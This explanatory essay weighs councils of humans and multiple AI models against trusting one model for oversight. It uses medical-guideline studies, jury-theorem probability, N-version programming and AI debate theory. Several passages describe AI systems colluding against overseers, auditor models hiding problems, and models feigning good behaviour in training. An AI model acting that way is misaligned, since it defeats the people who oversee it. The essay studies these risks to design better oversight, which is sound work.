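# Councils of Humans and AI Agents as an Alternative to Trusting One Model

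## One trusted model or a council of many

A council of humans and AI agents is a group of AI models, people or both that jointly judges an answer or an action under a fixed procedure. The main alternative is an oracle arrangement, in which people rely on the answer or verdict of one trusted model. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check without help.

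The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted, as the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues were concerned that people have time to look at only a small part of what an AI system does in training. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were writing about a shortage of human ability, with systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Extra models plainly help with the shortage of time, since they read quickly. It is much less obvious whether they help people who could not recognise the right answer anyway, and most of the disagreement about councils is over this question.

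### Why checking becomes difficult

Most AI training assumes that a person can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that assumption holds. The easiest are tasks a person can do and so can demonstrate to a machine. Next are tasks a person can't do but can judge on sight, such as making a robot do a backflip. In harder tasks, a person can't judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice. Someone else must then point it out, and that criticism may itself be flawed.

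The natural remedy is to give the human checker an AI assistant, but people can trust the assistant too much. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind scientist described her team's work on an assistant that helps people rate the factual accuracy of AI answers. She worried that even if the assistant made people more accurate overall, they could do worse than they would have alone when it was wrong. She did not yet have figures. *READY or Not* (2026) cites much broader evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a checker therefore does not guarantee better checking, whether that checker is a single assistant or part of a council.

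### A medical guideline before one trusted model

Suppose a medical society has had an AI system write a guideline on follow-up after bowel polyp removal. The draft makes sixty recommendations, each labeled strong or weak and graded on the evidence behind it, and cites several hundred papers. Doctors across a country will follow it. The society's committee has a few evenings to decide whether to approve it.

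Recent studies suggest what could be wrong with such a draft. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) put 59 clinical questions to GPT-5, each based on a statement from a European bowel guideline. The content of the answer matched the guideline in 54 cases, but the wording suited the strength of the recommendation for 38 of 44 strong recommendations and only 5 of 15 weak ones. Where the guideline's experts had meant "consider", the model tended to write "should". A busy reader who knows the field would see that the medicine was correct and miss the overstated certainty.

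Other errors are cruder but easy to miss because of where they appear. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, had two models draft an update to a German lymphoma guideline. OpenAI's o4-mini-high invented twelve studies. It also reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of its draft but only 5 of 13 in the second, so a committee that sampled the opening pages would have been reassured. These models date from 2025 and newer ones will have different error rates, but such errors remain hard to find by spot checks.

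Under an oracle arrangement, the society asks the one model it trusts most whether the draft is fit to publish, and acts on the answer. This is fast and cheap, and the society has only one system to test. If that model is more accurate than anyone else available, further opinions may only dilute its judgement. But the society turned to the model because it could not check the draft itself, so it cannot tell a sound approval from a mistaken one. If the trusted model shares the drafting model's tendency to use "should", the error goes to print. The model is a single point of failure, so if it fails, the whole arrangement fails. Some researchers accept this and try to build a model that deserves that trust, as in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal.

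### The same guideline before a council

The society could instead appoint a council of three models from different companies, a bowel specialist, and a methodologist who grades medical evidence. How the council behaves depends on five choices: who the members are, what they see of each other's work, how their verdicts are combined into one decision, who has authority to act, and what record they share.

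*From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (Haas, Rinderknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a real panel similar to the guideline council. The study compared five guidelines on penile cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified each guideline's position on each of 68 recommendations, making 340 judgements. Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 then reviewed them. All three confirmed 311, and the remaining 29 went back for reassessment. Haas and colleagues used three models because three is the smallest number that allows a majority without ties. They chose models from different companies for variety, but warned that this does not guarantee independence. Gemini was also reviewing its own classifications, and the guideline council would do better to keep the drafting model off the panel.

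The number of independent opinions on a council depends on what its members see of each other's work. When Knauer and colleagues used models to audit published guidelines, Gemini listed suspected errors and OpenAI's model then filtered the list. This saves work, but the team could not rule out that the list had influenced the second model's judgments. The society could instead have each model submit its objections before seeing anyone else's, then let members read and discuss each other's views before giving a final verdict. The human members also need access to the raw material. In the penile cancer project, four outside experts rated 62 items that the models had kept, so they could not tell whether the models had wrongly removed others.

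An aggregation rule turns separate verdicts into one decision. It may be a majority, a weighted vote, consensus, or a rule that any single objection stops the work. If only one of the three models notices the overconfident "should", a majority vote lets the error through, while a single-objection rule sends the recommendation back. But the single-objection rule also sends back more sound recommendations. If each model wrongly objects to 5% of them, independently of the others, that rule sends back about nine of every sixty sound recommendations, while a majority rule sends back fewer than one on average.

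Authority is separate from voting. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system their company built for financial data, in which the agents that write code can never approve it. Critic agents hold a veto, and when they contradict each other the case goes to a person. Passing a case to a person when members disagree or are unsure is called escalation. For the guideline, the society might let any model recommend revision but let only the two people release the document.

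In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave 52 clinical papers to GPT-5.1, along with nine questions that a European expert panel had already answered. The model's advice matched the panel's fully or nearly so in six of nine areas. They differed mostly where the evidence was very poor, with the model giving cautious advice and the panel declining to give any. Facts about hernias can't settle which response is right, because that depends on how much evidence a profession wants before it tells doctors what to do. The people who answer for the guideline should make that decision, but they have to be able to make it. *READY or Not* points out that mandatory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check.

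The last choice concerns shared memory, a store of notes, results or past cases that several members read and write. In the guideline council, it might hold every objection with its outcome and the citations members have already looked up, so that no one repeats the work. Haas and colleagues archived their prompts, model versions and outputs, which lets outsiders consult the log afterwards and trace how an error came in. A notebook that members rely on while working can also spread an error from one member to the others.

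### Debate, consultancy and cross-checking

Members can also examine a question before anyone gives a verdict, for example through debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model judges. One model might defend recommendation 31 while the other argues that the cited trials do not support it. The specialist then decides which argument is stronger, which should be easier than reading all the trials.

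In consultancy, one model argues to a judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate because comparing the two shows what the opponent contributes.

In cross-checking, one member examines another's work for errors, with no side to defend. The lymphoma team's audit worked this way. Across 28 recently updated cancer guidelines, the two models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document. They also found some errors of substance, including a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score that could place a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. Human reviewers had let these errors through. Computing cost less than $0.50 per document, and human verification took 10 to 15 minutes. But Knauer and colleagues did not have anyone reread the guidelines in full, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

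### Where a single point of failure can hide

A council is appealing because one bad member should not make it fail. This works only if the members do not all depend on the same thing, and they might share a dependency in at least five places.

The most familiar problem with councils is an error that all members share. *Oropharyngeal cancer management in the era of artificial intelligence for optimal decision-making* (de Castro, Dedivitis and colleagues, 2026) compared four chatbots with an American throat cancer guideline. For two groups of patients with advanced tumours, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all left out chemotherapy before the main treatment, and only Gemini mentioned it. A majority vote would therefore have omitted an option that the guideline includes. Perplexity also runs on other companies' models, including versions of GPT and Claude, so the three votes may have been closer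 to two. This example is only an illustration, because the chatbots are old and an AI model did the comparing. Error correlation measures the problem on a scale from 0, when members' mistakes are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical.

Council members that have nothing else in common can still make the same error if they rely on the same source. In the lymphoma study, a model copied an invalid trial number from a published paper. Three unrelated models reading that paper could all report the same wrong number, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A member who checked the trial registry would find the mistake at once.

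The aggregator is the person or program that turns verdicts into a decision. If one model summarises five opinions for the committee and drops an objection, the society is again relying on a single model without knowing it. The penile cancer workflow does something similar by design, as it sent a disputed classification to one of the objecting models for correction.

Shared memory becomes a point of failure when council members stop checking what is in it. If one member wrongly records citation 112 as sound, the other four won't check it.

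The fifth place is a duty assigned to nobody. The specialist assumes that the models have compared the drug doses with the product labels, but the models' instructions mention only citations. Every member does its assigned job, yet nobody checks the doses, and the wrong dose goes out. This is called diffusion of responsibility, in which members neglect a problem because each treats it as someone else's task.

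All of these are accidents. A council can also fail through collusion, in which members coordinate against the interest of the people they serve.

### From debate to checks and balances

The modern form of the idea owes much to "AI Safety via Debate", a 2018 paper by researchers then at OpenAI. In its proposal, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than consider every destination.

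All of this rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues stated openly and left to be tested by experiment. They listed many reasons why it might fail. For example, a judge may cling to a false belief that one debater plays to. One of the remedies they suggested was a majority vote of several judges. They also meant debate mainly as a way to train models, and wrote that after training it is enough to take the agents' opening answers and skip the argument. A council can therefore be used to train a single trusted model, so the two arrangements are less opposed than they first appear.

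Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, extends the idea beyond debate. It borrows Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, knowing that some of the applicants are manipulative. The child cannot judge them, but might get them to criticise each other and then need only verify simple facts. In the AI equivalent, which Karnofsky calls "checks and balances", some AI systems would look for security holes that others could exploit, criticise their plans, and audit their behaviour at random. The auditors would be rewarded in training for exposing misleading answers, whereas the systems they audit are rewarded for answers that people rate highly.

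Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay gives two ways this could go wrong. The AI systems might coordinate against people, with auditors keeping quiet about the worst problems they find. Or people might be unable to judge a dispute between AI systems, just as an eight-year-old might be unable to referee an argument between two adults. To prevent coordination, he suggests making the systems different from one another, so that a deceptive one would have to fool many different systems. Eric Drexler has similarly argued that collusion is avoidable. But diversity doesn't help if people can't follow the argument. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

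### How to judge the evidence

A council has to beat its best member, which is much harder than beating its average member. Suppose three models are right 80%, 85% and 92% of the time, and their majority vote is right 90% of the time. The vote is more accurate than the typical model, but less accurate than the strongest model alone. The accuracy of the council's most accurate member working alone is called the best-member baseline. This standard is demanding because it assumes someone knows in advance which member is best. When nobody does, a council that comes close to the baseline is still useful because it reduces the risk of relying on a weaker model.

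A council also adds overhead, including delay, false alarms and the hours of the people involved. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues put the overhead of their critics at 38.6% across 522 working sessions. A fair comparison would give the single model similar extra resources to improve its own answers. Sometimes one added instruction is enough, even for a problem the society might have convened a council to solve. When Maida and colleagues told GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the evidence, the number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59.

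It also matters which kinds of failure a council catches. Three models may be excellent at finding one another's random slips, such as a mistyped dose, but useless against a habit they all picked up in training. Even if a council does well in an experiment where every member is honest, that doesn't show what would happen if one member tried to get a bad guideline through.

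## When extra judges help, according to probability theory

The oldest mathematical argument for adding judges is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Their errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong does not change the odds that another is. Then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

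If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (20.48%), exactly four are right (40.96%) and all five are right (32.77%). The panel fails 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. With eleven such judges, the failure rate drops to about 1.2%.

The same arithmetic works against judges who are worse than chance. Five judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. This matters for councils because people convene them for hard questions, and a question can be hard because the obvious answer is wrong.

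The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. Whether a trial supports a recommendation does have one, but GPT-5.1 and the hernia experts disagreed about how much evidence a profession should want before it gives advice, a question that may not have a correct answer.

### One cause behind several votes

Most later work on the theorem has tried to relax the assumption of independence. Secret ballots do not guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same misleading witness or flawed method can mislead people who never influence one another. Collecting each model's objections separately, as the medical society might, would not guarantee independence either, for the same reason.

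Suppose each of the five judges is still right 80% of the time, but on 40% of questions a common cause leads all five to give the same answer, which is also right 80% of the time. On the other 60% they judge independently. The common cause makes the whole panel wrong on 0.4 × 20% = 8% of all questions, and a majority of judges err independently on another 0.6 × 5.8% = 3.5%. The panel now fails 11.5% of the time instead of 5.8%, although each judge is as accurate as before.

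The error correlation in this example is 0.4, the same as the share of questions affected by the common cause. Adding more judges, even a thousand, would shrink only the 3.5% and leave the 8% unchanged. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, its failure rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

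effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of judges, and the mean correlation is the average over all pairs of judges. For the panel above, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9 votes. The result stays below 1 / mean correlation, which is 2.5 here, however large k becomes. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. The 0.4 in the example is realistic for AI panels, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models on one test.

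The effective number of votes measures how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, so it can mislead as a guide to how often the majority is right. The five correlated judges have 1.9 effective votes, but their majority is wrong 11.5% of the time, only slightly more often than that of three independent judges (10.4%).

Two panels with the same correlation can also differ in accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, notes that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three judges are right at the same time. A model described by Karge (2026) in *Bridging Dependence* shows that the difference in accuracy can be large. In this model, each judge copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise decides alone. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the judges, the correlation between any two judges is the square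 of the copying probability. A correlation of 0.4 therefore means that each judge copies the leader 63% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each judge is right only 29% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong too. Five such judges fail 17% of the time, and a very large panel fails 20% of the time, as often as the leader alone.

Yet when the correlation is low, a large panel does better under the opinion-leader model than under the all-or-nothing common cause. If the judges copy the leader less than 37.5% of the time, which means a correlation below about 0.14, a large enough panel will outvote a mistaken leader, and its failure rate approaches zero as it grows. Under the common cause, a correlation of 0.1 keeps the failure rate from falling below 2%, however large the panel. So anyone designing a council needs to know how its members come to share errors as well as how often they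 do.

Errors can coincide even without a leader or a shared source, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, which contains a trap. The average is still 80%. Five judges working independently reach a correct majority 81.1% of the time, barely better than one judge, because most of them usually get the trap questions wrong. Adding judges helps very little unless the new ones find different questions hard.

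This difficulty affects the whole theory. The independence assumption is plausible only if we hold the judges' circumstances fixed, including the evidence they share. But in some of those circumstances, the evidence is misleading and the judges do worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours a weaker theorem, which assumes that judges are competent more often than not. Under this theorem, accuracy still rises with the size of the group but levels off below 100%, because adding judges can't make up for misleading evidence.

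### When the best member should decide alone

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone, even when the judges are independent. If three judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the two weaker judges correct the strongest judge's mistake in 4.9% of cases but wrongly outvote it in 8.1%. The majority is therefore right 86.8% of the time, 3.2 percentage points below the best judge.

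The weaker judges would each have to reach 75% for the vote to match the best judge alone. Adding more weak judges can also make up for their lower accuracy, but slowly. With four 70% judges beside the best one, the majority is right 89.0% of the time, and with six it is right 91.1%. It therefore takes seven judges, all independent, to gain about one point over the best judge alone.

The obvious fix is to weight the votes. For independent judges, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the judge's odds of being right. A 90% judge has odds of 9 to 1 and a 70% judge has odds of 7 to 3, so one 90% judge gets more weight than two 70% judges combined. The weighted vote then always follows the best judge, so the council makes the same decisions as an oracle arrangement but costs more to run.

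But if the society doesn't know which judge is best and picks one of the three at random, it will be right 76.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the majority. Political philosophers defend large electorates in a similar way, arguing that nobody can identify the most competent citizens reliably enough to hand them the decision. With AI models, the society can at least test them on questions whose answers it already knows. How much that helps depends on whether the model that does best on the test is also best on questions the society cannot check.

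### How many objections should stop the work

Majority voting suits questions where both possible mistakes are equally serious. But when checking a guideline, letting a wrong dose through is much worse than rechecking a correct one. Suppose five independent checkers each catch half of all flaws and each wrongly object to 5% of sound recommendations. If a single objection blocks publication, a flaw gets through only when all five miss it, so the panel catches 96.9% of flaws but also blocks 22.6% of sound recommendations. The table compares this rule with ones that require more objections, and shows what happens when the checkers share one draw 40% of the time, as the judges did earlier.

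| Objections needed to block | Flaws caught, independent | Sound items blocked, independent | Flaws caught, correlation 0.4 | Sound items blocked, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.9% | 22.6% | 78.1% | 15.6% |
| Two | 81.3% | 2.3% | 68.8% | 3.4% |
| Three (a majority) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 2.1% |

The majority rule catches no more flaws than one checker would, so its only benefit is fewer false alarms. Requiring two objections is a good compromise in this example because it catches four-fifths of flaws and blocks few sound recommendations.

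The right choice depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one recommendation in ten is flawed and the checkers are independent, acting on a single objection is better than waiting for two only when a missed flaw is more than about twelve times as bad as a needless review. That is probably true of a drug dose but not of a misplaced comma, so the society could reasonably use different rules for the two.

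Correlation lowers the catch rate most for the single-objection rule, which people choose for safety. That rule works because one checker may see what the other four missed, which happens less often when they all miss the same things. In the table, the drop is almost nineteen points. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that correlation always lowers this rule's catch rate in a simplified model where all members have the same error rates and share one common influence. They also allow the correlation to differ between good and bad cases, which matters because checkers might agree easily on sound work and still miss different flaws, or the reverse.

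Li and Hai then tested how much the choice of rule matters. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, and collected 174,384 votes. They used half of the items to choose how many approvals each committee should require, and the other half to measure the result. Plain majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the threshold by how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections were, but treating the models as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlation between models reduced it to 50.77.

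About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from asking which mistake was worse, which a committee can do without measuring correlations. Modelling correlation added a smaller but real gain. But these were yes-or-no tasks with known answers, and the test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used to set the thresholds. A council reviewing a new kind of document would have less data for setting its thresholds.

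### Reading a split vote, and a unanimous one

People who consult a council usually see how its members voted and may lose confidence when the vote is split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often votes would split under Condorcet's assumptions. They counted a panel as visibly divided when at least two members were on each side, since a lone dissenter could have made a mistake. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a divided panel about 61% of the time.

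As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. The correct majority does so faster only if each adviser is more than 80% accurate. For a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is one adviser's accuracy, and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. Both factors equal 0.8 when p = 0.8.

For advisers who are right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, a split becomes at least as likely as a correct majority once the panel is large enough. That happens at 32 advisers if each is right 75% of the time, at 14 if each is right 70%, and at 6 if each is right 60%. The two events overlap, so a divided panel can still have a correct majority, and the 80% line does not mark the point where councils stop working. Sasahara and colleagues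 leave open how people react to splits.

The margin of a vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. Fourteen independent advisers at 70% have a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 vote the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right. It makes sense to trust a narrow verdict less, though it is still much more reliable than a coin toss.

All of this assumes independence, and a common cause can make unanimous verdicts less reliable than divided ones. If the five 80% judges are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in a thousand times. If they share a draw on 40% of questions, as before, unanimous verdicts are wrong 13.4% of the time and divided verdicts 8.6% of the time. Divided verdicts are more reliable here because judges who share a draw always agree, so a split means they judged that question independently.

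Real models do not switch between total independence and total conformity, so the reversal will rarely be this clean. Even so, users can't tell from a unanimous vote whether five judges found the truth or shared an error. Sasahara and colleagues suggest checking whether a panel splits as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would. If it splits too rarely, even after allowing for easy questions and members of unequal accuracy, its members are probably not independent. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to treat unanimity in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign.

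### Common causes in engineering

Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure, when one event disables several protections that were supposed to back each other up. If two barriers each fail once in 100 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both once in 1,000 emergencies, joint failure becomes about eleven times as likely. About 90% of that risk comes from the power supply, so improving either barrier would reduce it only slightly.

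Drawing on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) concludes that engineers should aim for functional independence rather than mere duplication. Two alarms are less likely to fail together if they measure different physical quantities and use separate power supplies and signal paths. In the guideline council, a member who checks the trial registry instead of the published paper provides this kind of independence.

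In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that having separate teams write the same program would be enough. In N-version programming, the teams work without contact, their versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Two-version systems were already in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems went to a safe state after a disagreement, without determining which program was right, but neither could react if both programs made the same error.

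Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the main test, in which the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

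Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so local teaching cannot explain the shared failures.

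The causes were ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true mathematically but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as in the trap questions above. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said it did not show that N-version programming is useless.

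Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recently repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these again failed together more often than expected if they failed independently, on 429 of a million inputs rather than 115. Voting still clearly helped. Across all possible trios, voting reduced average failures to 131, from 387 for a single program, and more than two-thirds of the trios did not fail at all.

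Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, which is a large gain from adding two programs. The gain would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently, since the number of joint failures expected in that case implies an average of less than one failure per trio. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore have greatly overestimated the reliability of voting.

Testing alone can't fully show whether a particular panel is independent enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million cases, one needs about three million consecutive cases without a failure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability life-critical software requires. A medical society will never see millions of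 comparable guidelines, so any claim that its council almost never fails has to rest partly on an argument about why the members would fail differently.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this kind of argument to methods of making AI systems safe. If ten safety methods each fail 10% of the time and disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if the methods always fail together. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven methods would fail under each of seven conditions, such as AI systems colluding or a model learning early in training to feign good behaviour.

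Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. The two methods that rely on AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion. Debate pairs better with representation engineering, which alters the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model may generalise dangerously from its safety training. The only definite weakness the table lists for Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposal for a single trustworthy model, is that developers may not be willing to pay for it.

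These are two researchers' judgements rather than measured failure rates, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are sometimes inconsistent. For example, their table lists one method, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Still, if the analysis is right, three models trained on human ratings by three different companies could share all five of those weaknesses.

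## What theory says about debate, collusion and a single honest model

Voting theory is about how to combine the verdicts of judges whose accuracy is taken as given. Debate theory is about whether an argument between two AI models can make one judge more accurate, even on questions far too large for that judge to work through. Its results are theorems about an idealised game, so how well they apply in practice depends heavily on which of their assumptions real models and people would meet.

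### How a debate narrows a question

Theorists treat a debate between two players, again called Alice and Bob, as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players take turns picking out one part of what the opponent just said, until they disagree about a single claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge rules on that claim alone, and the player who was right about it wins.

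Suppose Alice has run a calculation of a million steps and Bob thinks her result is wrong. Alice states her intermediate result at the halfway point. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks the half where he thinks it is. Alice then states her result at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand. Each extra round doubles the length of the calculation they can check this way, so 100 rounds would be enough for about 10³⁰ steps.

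The main theorem in the 2018 debate paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei relies on this kind of narrowing. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE includes problems such as working out who would win certain board games from a given position, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

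The theorem makes two strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one always knows the best reply, and the judge never errs on the final claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. If Alice is a much better debater than Bob, he may lose even when he is right.

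Under these assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation. Bob either accepts the calculation or gives the address of one step that he says does not follow. The judge reads the address, then the disputed result and the two inputs it came from. For a calculation of *s* steps, this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. A calculation of a million steps therefore takes 23 bits, 20 of which are the address.

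Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE while the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. They estimate that a question a million bits long would take about 20 queries. This is close to the theoretical minimum, and the theorem allows some multiple of it. For example, if the judge's procedure for deciding the debate took a trillion steps, their method would need only 43 queries.

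But a query in this model is one bit of a transcript, which is much simpler than a question to a bowel specialist, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the saving would hold with more realistic debaters or with a language model as judge. They also say it is unclear whether a third debater would reduce the judge's work. So this theory gives a reason to have one opponent, but not yet several.

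### Arguments too long to refute

Bob won the halving game because he knew which half contained the error. He can tell which half if he can rerun the calculation, but with a long argument he may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

Suppose Alice defends a recommendation with a chain of 100 inferences. One is false, but it looks as plausible as the rest, and even Alice may not know which one it is. If her opponent, Bob, has to pick a step for the judge to check, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. Telling the judge to distrust long arguments doesn't help, because a sound argument of 100 steps would look the same. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that an equally capable opponent cannot easily refute. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated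 Arguments*, natural ways of splitting a debate into smaller debates have the same problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial fix in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They treated a task as a fixed procedure that sometimes requires a person's judgement, such as whether each passage of a long contract is correct. Their protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only enough computing power to carry out the procedure, and the person judging answers very few questions.

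The doubly-efficient debate protocol works only if the debaters can carry out the whole procedure. If a claim splits into 99 sub-claims, each of those into 99 more, and each of those into another 99, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol could settle such a debate with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree. That soon becomes impossible as the number of levels grows.

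In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments when the split is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims do not change the conclusion. Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. They add that although the estimator can always beat a dishonest prover, its winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on the prover's, which would make the estimator harder to train.

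Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same stable arguments but removes both weaknesses. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her, and she names 66 as examples. If fewer than half of the 99 support her, at least 17 of those 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, without knowing which are false, and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. After eleven draws, her chance of escaping detection is below 5%.

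If Alice names only 50 papers, one false example would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check nearly all of them. In this protocol, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses immediately.

Sensitivity is measured by the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. When Bob chooses his odds well, a random draw catches a false claim at least 1/ρ of the time. The value of ρ is 4 for the majority of 66 papers, 50 for the majority of 50 papers, and 100 for the chain of 100 inferences that must all be true.

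When sub-claims have sub-claims of their own, Alice has to tell another lie at each level to defend the previous one, and Bob has to find each lie. A false answer therefore loses at least one debate in ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 repeats are enough for a 95% chance of catching her. Checking everything could mean examining all 970,299 claims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

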